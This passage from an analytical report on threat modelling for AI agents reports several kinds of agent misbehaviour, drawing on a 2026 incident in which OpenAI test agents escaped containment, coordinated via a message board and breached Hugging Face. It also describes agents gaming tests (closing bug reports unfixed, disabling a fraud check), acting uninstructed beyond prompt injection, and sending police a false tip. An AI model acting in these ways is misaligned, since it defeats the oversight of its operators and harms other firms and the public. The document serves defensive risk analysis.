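The EU code's entry on loss of control fits the third reading, because OpenAI could not reliably direct agents whose activity it had not understood. But that entry concerns the developer's control of its own model. Hugging Face's position fits another threat on the governance lists, missing accountability, because the company had not agreed to the test and could not have stopped it. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies the event as direct harm to property and organisational assets. This classification covers Hugging Face's loss but does not establish who should be held accountable for it.

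California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of endangering the public by testing models without adequate ones. The state is suing under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

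The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and described the steps OpenAI has since taken to deal with "misaligned model activity". Each side has chosen the reading that helps its case, since misalignment looks like an unsolved research problem shared by the whole industry, while a nuisance looks like one company's conduct. Both readings can be true, because a model can act against its developer's intent in a way that the developer should have expected.

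The evidence on foreseeability partly favours California. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after an automated alert, responders linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the message board in early July, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A company with that information could reasonably have expected another escape, even if it could not have foreseen 700 agents attacking one firm.

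OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. California counters that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes "rare" harder to accept, but the figure alone does not show how serious the other cases were or how many tests OpenAI ran.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". California's argument does not require malicious intent, because it depends on what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment. In a statement from the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general warned of an imminent risk of substantial harm to its members' states.

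On this reading, the safeguards concern people and duties. Someone needs the authority to halt a test when the first alert arrives, and a reason to do so even though this delays the research. That reason could be a court order or the prospect of paying damages.

### Source and target

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, whose definitions help to separate these readings. It refers to "super intelligence" or SI agents, but defines them much as NIST's January request for information defined agent systems. It defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take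 it. The incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the organisation.

An incident is a control incident if an AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident if a system or its information is the target. A thief who logs in with a stolen password causes only a cybersecurity incident, while an agent that contacts outsiders without authorisation may cause only a control incident. The July break-in was both, because OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's systems were a target. The June takeover of OpenAI's software store also fits both definitions, although the source and the target both belonged to OpenAI.

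The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A plausible example occurred on 8 May, when an agent in training could not open the files its task required and tried unsuccessfully to force a route to the internet. If OpenAI had recorded and investigated such attempts as near-misses, it might have noticed the pattern before July.

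Some of the agencies' ten practices address the same weaknesses. The agencies advise developers to use disposable infrastructure where possible, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise developers to verify containment before resuming an agent's work, which is directly relevant to OpenAI's restart of 7 July. The agencies wrote the practices after the break-in, so their close fit with it does not show that they would catch a different kind of incident.

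"Uninstructed" is harder to apply when agents direct one another. METR randomly sampled 30 agents from the message board and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the main organiser. If that organiser counted as an adversarial source, its followers would have acted on instructions and the definition would exclude them. It makes more sense to trace a chain of assignments back to its origin. Here no person had directed the organiser to cheat, so the whole chain was uninstructed.

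The operator's instructions can also be too broad to settle the matter. KQED wrote that the models "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building". The agencies advise operators to state a task's scope and limits clearly, which protects against misunderstanding and makes incidents easier to classify.

### When an agent goes beyond a planted instruction

The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or from a backdoor planted in the model, and do not count such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This works for a simple hijack, where the agent does what the attacker asked, but less well when the agent then does something the attacker did not ask for.

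Suppose a stranger files a bug report with a planted instruction to send the payment software's error logs to an outside address. The example agent tries to send them, but the firm's network blocks the transfer. Although the planted text contains nothing about what to do next, the agent publishes the logs in a software package that anyone can download.

The agent was following an instruction when it tried to send the logs, but publishing them could count as instructed or uninstructed. The main definition depends on whether anyone directed the agent to take *the action*, and nobody told it to publish the logs. But the agencies' footnote covers actions "resulting from" an injection, and without the injection the agent would have had no reason to publish anything.

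It is better to judge each action separately, because otherwise a single planted sentence could excuse everything an agent did for the rest of the session. The phrase "primary cause" also allows for an incident with more than one cause. Judging each action is hard because no instruction spells out every step. An agent told to send logs has to choose a file format, and that choice should count as instructed. A workable rule would treat ordinary steps towards the attacker's request as instructed, and a step that bypasses a control as uninstructed unless the attacker asked for that too. If the planted text had said "get the logs out by any means", more of the agent's actions would count as instructed.

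The firm can also test the case with a replay like those UK AISI ran. In a simulation, the engineer asks the agent to send harmless logs to an approved address, and the network blocks the transfer. If the agent publishes them anyway, it tends to get round controls even without a malicious stranger's involvement. If it stops and reports the problem in every replay, the wording of the injection probably mattered more.

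If the replay shows the tendency, the firm should record two linked incidents, a cybersecurity incident that the stranger started and a control incident that the agent caused, and count the lost logs only once. If the firm records only the injection, it might improve its screening of bug reports but leave the agent free to publish other material that it cannot send.

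## Published attempts to merge the lists

A firm that records one leak as two linked incidents has merged its lists for a single event. Several groups have tried to merge the lists for all threats, and two cases involving the example agent help show how well those attempts work.

The first is specification gaming, an alignment threat. The firm rates its agents by how many bug reports they close, and an agent starts closing reports without fixing the bugs. The second is a governance threat. An agent tightens a refund rule, a shopper loses a refund, and nobody at the firm, the shop or the model's developer has to answer for the decision.

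### Pooling the entries of 74 lists

The simplest method is to collect every entry from every list and sort them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) did this at MIT in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched academic databases, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, and by March 2026 had extracted 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in two ways. One scheme has seven domains of hazard and harm, divided into 24 subdomains such as "governance failure" and "multi-agent risks". The other classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. They needed both schemes because some of the frameworks explain how risks arise while others list the resulting harms. A causal heading such as "unintended, after deployment" is too vague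 to identify a harm, and "unfair discrimination" leaves out the cause.

On average, a framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks include multi-agent risks. A firm that relies on a single list will therefore probably miss most of the kinds of risk that others have identified, though some of these won't matter to it. Slattery and colleagues excluded lists that cover only one category of risk, so the average across all published lists is probably lower.

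The figure of 1,725 counts entries, including both categories and their subcategories, so the same danger can appear many times under different names. A single term can also have more than one meaning. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

Specification gaming clearly belongs in the repository's subdomain 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, because the description there names reward hacking, a closely related term. The lost refund could go under governance failure (6.5) or poor transparency (7.4). The description of 6.5 begins with the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an AI system fails, while 7.4 covers a "responsibility gap" that opens when auditors cannot examine a system properly. Governance failure calls for clearer legal duties,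 and poor transparency for better records.

Slattery and colleagues put each entry only in its most relevant subdomain, so a reader who looks in one subdomain will miss related entries in another. One reviewer classified each entry, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The repository also lacks estimates of likelihood or severity, although a survey of 272 experts has since quantified risks using its categories.

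The repository works best as a check for omissions. A firm can go through the 24 subdomains and see whether its threat model covers each one. The repository is much less useful for planning defences, because most of the attacks on agents that OWASP lists, such as goal hijack and memory poisoning, would fall into the single subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks.

### One place for each threat, or several labels

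The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) arranges threats in a single hierarchy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. For example, the objective "goal hijacking" includes the technique of indirect prompt injection, which includes a subtechnique for disguising the planted instruction. The framework also has 25 categories of harmful content, such as malware and unauthorised medical advice. Cisco suggests that executives can work with the objectives while security staff work with the techniques.

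A hierarchy gives each technique one parent, which often doesn't fit real attacks. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that "detection evasion", which they place under supply chain compromise, helps with nearly every other objective. Harmful content fits even less well, since hallucination, where a model makes something up, appears beneath an attacker's objective although models hallucinate without any attacker.

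Chang and colleagues' framework has no entry for either of the example agent's two cases. The entries closest to specification gaming are goal manipulation and corruption of training signals, both of which are attacker actions. Because the top level consists of attackers' goals, no category fits an agent that nobody attacked. Chang and colleagues include accountability in their definition of AI security, but not among the framework's objectives, techniques or subtechniques. They compare the framework with its rivals on seven dimensions, which do not include misalignment or accountability, and give only their own a "yes" on all seven.

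Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, avoid the single-parent problem by giving each threat several labels. They reviewed 66 studies and described 32 families of threat in this form:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system the threat affects, such as the agent's memory. B is the boundary the threat crosses, such as the one between an agent and a tool. P is the security property it violates, such as confidentiality. A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a chain of agents. A threat can have more than one label of each type.

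Baek and colleagues show the benefit by comparing two studies of agents that send one another messages. In one, an attacker tampered with the messages to change what the agents did. The other measured how much personal data leaked from agent to agent. A list sorted only by boundary would treat tampering and leakage as the same threat, but agents connected in a chain were especially vulnerable to tampering, yet generally leaked less than agents in most other arrangements. A firm deciding how to connect its agents would need to know whether it cared more about preventing tampering or leaks.

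However, the labels don't record the order of events. A stranger might poison an agent's notes to obtain a credential, or steal a credential to poison the notes. Both attacks would have the same labels, but the firm would need to stop them at different points. An attack tree would show the order.

Baek and colleagues give specification gaming its own entry under threats to an agent's goals. The fit is imperfect because they define the property it violates, "goal integrity", as pursuing the authorised objective "without adversarial redirection", and an agent can close bug reports without fixing the bugs even if nobody has redirected it. They also list accountability as a property that a threat can violate, and it requires that people can observe important decisions and attribute them to someone. This covers a shopper who loses a refund because of a decision that nobody can trace, but not a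 shopper whose loss can be traced when nobody has a duty to repay it.

### An official list with mixed headings

Governments have taken a less systematic approach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA announced in May, groups risks under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand) wrote it.

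Both cases fit easily. The agencies discuss specification gaming under behaviour, with the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Under accountability, they describe several agents that share a task such as approving payments and get it wrong. Each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can work out which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies also advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns each risk. Of the four works, theirs deals most directly with missing accountability, but it is mainly for the organisation that runs the agents and offers little to the shopper.

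This breadth means that the headings describe different kinds of thing. Excess privilege is a weakness, behaviour is something an agent does, and an accountability gap may matter only after the damage is done. One scenario can therefore belong under several headings. In the agencies' own example of a behaviour risk, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The obvious remedy is to narrow those permissions, which would make this a privilege risk. Hallucination appears both under accountability, as a problem of accuracy, and under structural risks, when one agent accepts another's fabrication as fact.

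The agencies avoid some of these difficulties by recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few people would consider publishing payment software such a task, so the firm behind the example agent is already using it in a way the agencies advise against.

### Why crosswalks fail

A firm might prefer to keep its existing lists and connect them with a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one list to entries in another. The small crosswalk below starts from five of OWASP's ten entries and adds a row for missing accountability. Another analyst could reasonably choose different matches, which is one weakness of this approach.

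| OWASP entry | Five Eyes heading | MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Behaviour | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege; design and configuration | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Cascading failures | Structural; behaviour | 7.6 Multi-agent risks |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Behaviour; accountability | 3.1 False or misleading information; 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
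| Rogue agents | Behaviour | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
| No entry | Accountability | 6.5 Governance failure; 7.4 Lack of transparency |

The entries are of different kinds. Privilege abuse depends on a weakness, a cascading failure is a way that trouble spreads, and false information is close to the harm itself. One event could involve all three, so a match in the table means that two entries sometimes occur together, not that they have the same meaning.

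The matches are also many-to-many. Goal hijack and privilege abuse both map to subdomain 2.2, so an analyst who translates "goal hijack" into the MIT scheme and back could end up with "privilege abuse". Trust exploitation maps to two subdomains, so the analyst has to choose one or use both.

Matching entries by name or code number is also unsafe. OWASP uses "rogue agents" mainly for misaligned agents, while the Five Eyes guidance, under structural risks, uses it for agents that an attacker has compromised. In Slattery and colleagues' paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page for the same repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps the two numbers, so a crosswalk that used only the numbers could send a fraud case to the people who deal with weapons.

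The most expensive mistake is to count one event twice. Suppose the firm's security team estimates that privilege abuse costs €50,000 a year in expected loss, and its alignment team estimates €40,000 for specification gaming. Both figures include one shared scenario, worth €30,000 a year, in which an agent uses a credential it should not have to force a test to pass. Adding the two estimates gives €90,000, but the correct total is

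€50,000 + €40,000 − €30,000 = €60,000

If the firm deletes the gaming entry as a duplicate, its total falls to €50,000 and leaves out the €10,000 for gaming that needs no extra credential. Adding a governance list makes the sum harder, because the firm has to estimate the overlap between each pair of lists and the overlap among all three. It would be simpler to estimate each scenario once and note which entries apply to it.

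Crosswalks work better when they match threats to safeguards instead of to other threats. Cisco is linking the risks in its own framework to the requirements and controls in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A many-to-many match does little harm here, because a firm can buy a control once and use it against three threats.

### Testing a merged list against real incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) tests a merged list against recorded events. Huwyler merged the lists because security teams talk about technical weaknesses, while lawyers and boards need to know about liability and cost. His taxonomy therefore links nine domains of threat to five types of business loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation.

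He took 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and found a domain for every one.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains | 9 | 7% |

Huwyler concludes that academic researchers concentrate on novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable output make up most of what goes wrong in practice.

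Huwyler fitted all 133 incidents into the taxonomy, but this is weak evidence that its list of threats is complete, because the categories are broad. The misuse domain, for example, covers prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and staff who use AI tools without approval. Judging by their names, none of the taxonomy's detailed threats covers specification gaming or missing accountability. Every incident could still have fitted if none involved either problem, or if Huwyler classified those that did under other threats.

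The paper also contradicts itself. Its methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but misuse is well ahead in its results. Huwyler doesn't report that anyone else independently classified the incidents.

The finding about incidents is still plausible if it is taken to cover only public ones. A deepfake of a politician is meant to be seen, but an agent that closes bug reports without fixing anything may never be noticed outside the firm, or possibly even inside it. Huwyler accepts that biases and gradual loss of accuracy are probably under-reported for this reason.

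His claim about researchers has less evidence. He reviewed 47 main sources but does not report how many covered each subject. Baek and colleagues offer some indirect support. They looked closely at 22 experiments on attacking agents, most of which dealt with prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Only six involved more than one agent, and human oversight received little attention. But they searched specifically for security research, so their sample cannot show whether researchers neglect ordinary errors.

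The categories also distort the comparison. A study of a new kind of prompt injection looks like research on a novel attack, but a real case would count as misuse in Huwyler's table. Some of the apparent gap between research and practice may come from labelling the same threat differently.

Even if the gap is real, researchers may still have their priorities right, because part of their job is to study attacks before criminals use them. Huwyler's figures are most useful to a firm that has prepared for exotic attacks but overlooked the ordinary mistakes its agents will sometimes make.

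### Should the lists stay separate?

Baek and colleagues' choice of scope suggests one reasonable argument for keeping the lists separate. They include deceptive or misaligned behaviour only where someone induced it, implanted it or could exploit it, and they leave out alignment failures in general. They can therefore ask what the attacker could do in each experiment and how the researchers measured success. Those questions don't apply to an agent that closes bug reports on its own initiative, because no attacker is involved. Alignment researchers would want to know how often the agent does this and whether it understands that the firm would object.

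A merged list can also favour the profession that compiles it. Cisco's hierarchy starts from attackers and has no entry for either of the example agent's cases. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. That is sensible for stolen credentials, but a cybersecurity team seldom has the authority to decide whether a shopper can appeal against a lost refund.

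A long merged list is also harder to use. People can work through OWASP's ten entries in a meeting, but not 1,725. Separate lists can change at their own pace. MITRE now updates its catalogue of attacks every month, while the MIT team reviews new documents twice a year.

The usual reply is that the threats overlap. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* calls AI security and AI safety inseparable, because attackers combine technical exploits with harmful content. Chang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing training data. This is a good argument for combining security and safety, but the example still centres on an attacker, so it does little to justify adding misalignment or accountability.

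The break-in at Hugging Face is a better argument for merging. OpenAI's responders had fixed the flaw in its software store but not what drove the agents to exploit it, and an alignment researcher working with them might have objected to restarting the test. The Five Eyes agencies say more generally that privilege, behaviour, structure and accountability can interact in unpredictable ways. They recommend analysing the whole system with STPA, a hazard analysis method that starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and doesn't depend on a list of threats.

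Much of this disagreement goes away if the firm separates thinking of threats from recording and estimating them. Several lists are better than one for thinking of threats, because someone who starts from attackers will notice different things from someone who starts from models or the public. To record and estimate threats, the firm needs a single register in which each scenario appears once, with labels from every list that applies. The US agencies' incident definitions of October 2026 already allow multiple labels, since one event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

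A shared register also exposes scenarios that no team would claim but someone still has to be responsible for. For example, when an agent closes bug reports without fixing the bugs, the security team sees no intruder, the governance team has received no complaint, and the firm may not have an alignment team.

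## A combined threat model for one agent, by asset and time horizon

The firm behind the example agent has to decide what to protect, and over what period, before it can build a shared register of scenarios.

### Six kinds of asset and three horizons

Data and credentials include payment records, error logs and the keys to the cloud account. Money and operations cover the firm's funds, its customers' funds and the service that moves them. Model and code integrity means that nobody has made harmful changes to the agents, their notes or the payment software. Other firms' systems are on the list because the agents publish packages that run on them. Human oversight is the staff's ability to see what the agents are doing, stop them and undo their actions. Public institutions, such as the police and the courts, are included because the agents could damage their work.

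There is already a real case of an agent affecting public institutions, which a firm could easily overlook in its threat model. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays The Verge's account, in which Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 visa forms through a US State Department website. The police and anyone they wrongly suspect bear much of the harm from a false tip, so a register of the developer's own losses would barely include it.

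Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, count only the developer's losses when they analyse a coding agent inside an AI company. They argue that including society's losses would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. The payment firm can include both kinds of loss if each entry states who would bear it.

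The shortest time horizon, current permissions, covers what the agents could do today with the access they already have. The next covers one or two further generations of models, which may be more capable and may also get more access because people trust them more. The longest is five years or more and includes changes outside the firm, such as in how many payment companies depend on the same model. There is less evidence for longer horizons. Incidents and tests reveal a lot about current permissions, but scenarios five years away rest mostly on argument.

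### Writing a threat as a scenario

"Prompt injection" is too vague to plan against, and Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, shows why checking a system part by part doesn't fix that vagueness. In an attack like EchoLeak, the mailbox has proper access controls, the software filters retrieved text, and every tool is on an approved list, so each part passes its STRIDE check, but the data still leaks. Schneider instead picks a place where hostile text could enter and follows it through the agent's planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents, asking at each step what would stop the attack and what would happen if that safeguard failed.

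This method finds long attack paths, but it starts with an attacker, so it would miss the disabled fraud check. The combined model also follows paths step by step, but the source can be an agent, an employee or an ordinary business decision. Each scenario lists its source, whether anyone instructed the action, the path, the asset, the harm, the horizon, the evidence and the person responsible for dealing with it.

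For example, a customer files a bug report and attaches a log that contains an access key. An agent needs realistic data to reproduce the fault, so it uses the key to enter the customer's system and copies some records. The agent is the source of the threat, and nobody instructed it to do this. The asset is the customer's system, and the harm is an intrusion that the customer has to investigate. This could happen under the agent's current permissions. In the July break-in, agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found online, which is evidence that the threat is realistic. The security lead at the firm running the agent is responsible for this threat, and could remove keys from logs before agents read them.

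The table includes this scenario and seven others.

| Scenario | Source; instructed? | Asset and harm | Horizon | Lists | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted package: a bug report tells an agent to add code that copies card numbers | Stranger; yes | Other firms' systems: stolen card data | Current | Security | Similar real case (Cline) | Security lead |
| Leaked logs: the network blocks a planted request to send logs, so an agent publishes them | Stranger, then agent; partly | Data and credentials: logs become public | Current | Security, alignment | Real cases of similar steps, but not of the whole path | Security lead |
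| Borrowed key: an agent uses a customer's key to fetch test data | Agent; no | Other firms' systems: intrusion | Current | Alignment, security | Similar real case (Hugging Face) | Security lead |
| Disabled fraud check: an agent turns it off to pass a test | Agent; no | Money and operations: fraudulent payments | Current | Alignment | Cheating in tests | Head of payments |
| Excuse in the notes: an agent writes "test environment only", and later sessions skip checks | Agent; no | Model and code integrity: unsafe changes | Current | Alignment, security | Simulated replays | Engineer |
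| Thinning review: agents produce four times as many changes, and the engineer reads no more than before | The firm's own decisions; no | Human oversight: harmful changes go unread | Next one or two generations | Governance, alignment | Argument, and a study of review bottlenecks | Head of engineering |
| False report: an agent sends the police an accusation it has not checked | Agent; no | Public institutions: wasted police time | Next one or two generations, if agents get web access | Alignment, governance | Similar real case (Claude) | Head of compliance |
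| Common fault: most payment firms use one model, and an update makes it block genuine payments | Many firms' purchases; no | Money and operations: shoppers cannot pay | Five years or more | Governance, security | Argument | Chief executive |

Six of the eight scenarios belong to two lists, but each appears only once so that the firm doesn't count its losses twice. The excuse in the notes belongs on the security list as well because an attacker could plant the same sentence. The thinning review is based on a study that AI Forecast Ledger cites from Ars Technica. The study found that a human review bottleneck absorbs the efficiency gains from coding agents, which shows why firms would be tempted to review less but doesn't prove that they will.

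Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, and found four important duties with no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the duty to report incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these duties privately, but the payment firm should still check that each person in the table's last column has the authority to take access away from the agents.

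### Three causes of one malicious package

An attack tree can combine scenarios that end in the same harm. Suppose the harm at the top of the tree is a malicious package reaching customers. A stranger could cause this by prompt injection. An agent could cause it uninstructed, for example by adding code that switches off a customer's security settings so that an installation succeeds. A human insider could cause it on purpose. In each case, the package reaches customers only if review misses it.

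Suppose the firm has added a second AI model that reads every change, because the engineer reads only one in five. Together, the engineer and the second model catch four out of five malicious packages. All the numbers here are invented.

| Cause | Chance per year | Reaches customers if review misses 20% | Reaches customers if review misses 80% of uninstructed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
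| Uninstructed action | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Human insider | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of the three | | about 1.1% | about 1.7% |

If the causes are independent, the first total is

1 − (1 − 0.008)(1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.011

The second total is higher because the reviewing model may share the agent's faults. If an agent reasons that switching off a security setting is acceptable, a reviewer built on the same model may accept that reasoning. At a miss rate of 80%, review catches no more uninstructed actions than the engineer would alone by reading one change in five.

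The tree also lets the firm compare how much each safeguard would reduce the 1.7% total. Halving the number of injections would reduce it to about 1.3%. Replacing the reviewing model with one that doesn't share the agent's faults would bring it back to 1.1%. Testing each package for a day in a simulated shop would reduce it to about 0.85% if the test caught half of the malicious packages that review had missed. Testing reduces the total most because it works against all three causes. But if the same model designed the test, the test might miss the same things.

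Separate lists would have hidden much of this. A security team would have counted injection and the insider, arrived at 0.9%, and concluded that injection was almost the whole problem. It would have had little reason to ask which model does the reviewing, because the reviewer catches strangers' code well enough. An alignment team might have noticed the shared fault but not known how much the firm relied on the same review to stop injections. A governance specialist would have objected to the thin review but could not have said how much an improvement was worth.

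Schneider asks what happens if each safeguard is bypassed, misconfigured or known to the attacker. The combined model also needs to cover whether a safeguard could fail for the same reason as the thing it guards against. Schneider also checks each session for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The example agent has all three. The firm could let some agents read bug reports and only others publish, which should reduce the risk on the injection branch. This would do less to prevent uninstructed actions, because they don't need untrusted content.

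The figures depend heavily on one simplification, that a stranger tries only once. A stranger whose first bug report fails can file another. If review independently catches each attempt four times in five, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A 4% chance of such a persistent attacker would contribute about 2.7%, not 0.8%. The estimate for the insider branch could also be too low, because the insider might be the engineer who does the reviewing.

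### Finding failures that have no attacker

The tree covers only causes that someone has already thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for others. Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur.

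In STPA, a controller is a person or program that gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to estimate the state of the process, and chooses commands based on that estimate. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced the signal that normally indicates touchdown. The computer registered a landing and disabled the thrusters while the craft was still descending. There was no attacker, and the computer responded to the signal as designed.

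In the example, the engineer controls the agents, and the agents control what the firm publishes. The engineer receives feedback, including test results and the agents' own reports. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the method, lists four types of hazardous control action. The table applies them to the engineer's command to stop publishing.

| Type | In the example agent |
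|---|---|
| A necessary command is not given | The engineer sees only passing tests and lets a harmful package go out |
| An unsafe command is given | The engineer stops publishing halfway through an urgent repair, and customers keep the faulty version |
| The command comes too early or too late | The engineer stops publishing after customers have installed the package |
| The control stops too soon or goes on too long | The engineer fixes one flaw and lets the agents resume, although they still have the impossible task that led them to exploit it |

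OpenAI's restart of its cyber tests on 7 July was an error of the last type. An analyst could have written that row without knowing anything about message boards or the software store.

The final step is to look for causes. Carlucci and colleagues found two reasons why a stop command could come too late even when every part works. Someone may recognise the danger but have to wait for the organisation's approval, or the warning may reach that person late. They also noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring that reviewed an agent's session after it ended, so a warning could arrive after the company had accepted the agent's code. The payment firm could avoid this by holding each package until the monitor has finished checking it.

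Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, FRAM, which looks at how normal variation in everyday work can combine to cause harm even when every control works as designed. It produced four patterns:

- Controls drift together. Staff add exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and leave review rules unchanged as the work grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken control.
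- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation, so reviewers end up judging new work against standards that contain the agents' own biases.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and check whether the code does what the explanation claims, without judging it independently. A careful reviewer with plenty of time can still do this.

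The last two suggest easy changes for the example agent. The firm could keep some tests that agents can't edit and ask reviewers to assess the code before they see the explanation.

These findings are plausible but unconfirmed. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and used AI models to suggest some of the scenarios. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably find different hazards. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it suits drift and honest error better than a scheming agent. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because they lack the operational data, so the payment firm would have to rank them using its own records.

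AI tools that do the whole analysis for a firm have hazards of their own, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to them. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, or the tool's governing rules could change between runs. If the example agent's own model wrote its threat model, the shared-fault problem in the attack tree would arise again in the analysis itself.

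STPA's findings are most useful once they become rules that software can enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a calendar agent as its example. A user's newly booked appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker being involved, reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

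Doshi and colleagues identify everyone the agent affects, list what each person values, and define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. From that loss they derive a requirement about what emails may contain, and then a precise rule that software outside the model checks before each tool call. A rule can block, require or allow an action, or make it depend on a person's confirmation. For the example agent, the firm could block agents' edits to the fraud check, require a review before every release, allow corrections to documentation, and ask for confirmation of any change to how the software calculates payments.

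Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model. Their analysis quickly found leaks without the rules, but it found none once the rules were added, at least in the limited sequences of steps it explored. They had not yet built the rules into a working agent. The method also depends on correct labels for which data is private and what each tool can do. Like CaMeL, which fixes an agent's steps in advance, it suits narrow tasks better than the example agent's open-ended repairs.

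### Likelihoods in bands

Unlike STPA, probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each scenario is. Engineers use it for nuclear plants and spacecraft. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks it for AI systems that have little or no record of past failures.

Their assessors consider four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the access and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each in turn at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. This exercise is useful for looking one or two model generations ahead. If the agents became much better at understanding unfamiliar systems but kept today's permissions, one with a borrowed key could do far more than fetch test data.

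Assessors also consider harm from competence separately from harm from incompetence. An agent might disable the fraud check because it misunderstood the code, or because it understood the code well and found the quickest way to pass a test. Assessors then trace chains of events forwards from the system and backwards from a harm. For example, an assessor who starts with a shopper who can't pay for medicine could find the common fault, which one who starts with the firm's own agents might miss.

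To estimate likelihood, assessors split a scenario into steps and multiply, as in

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

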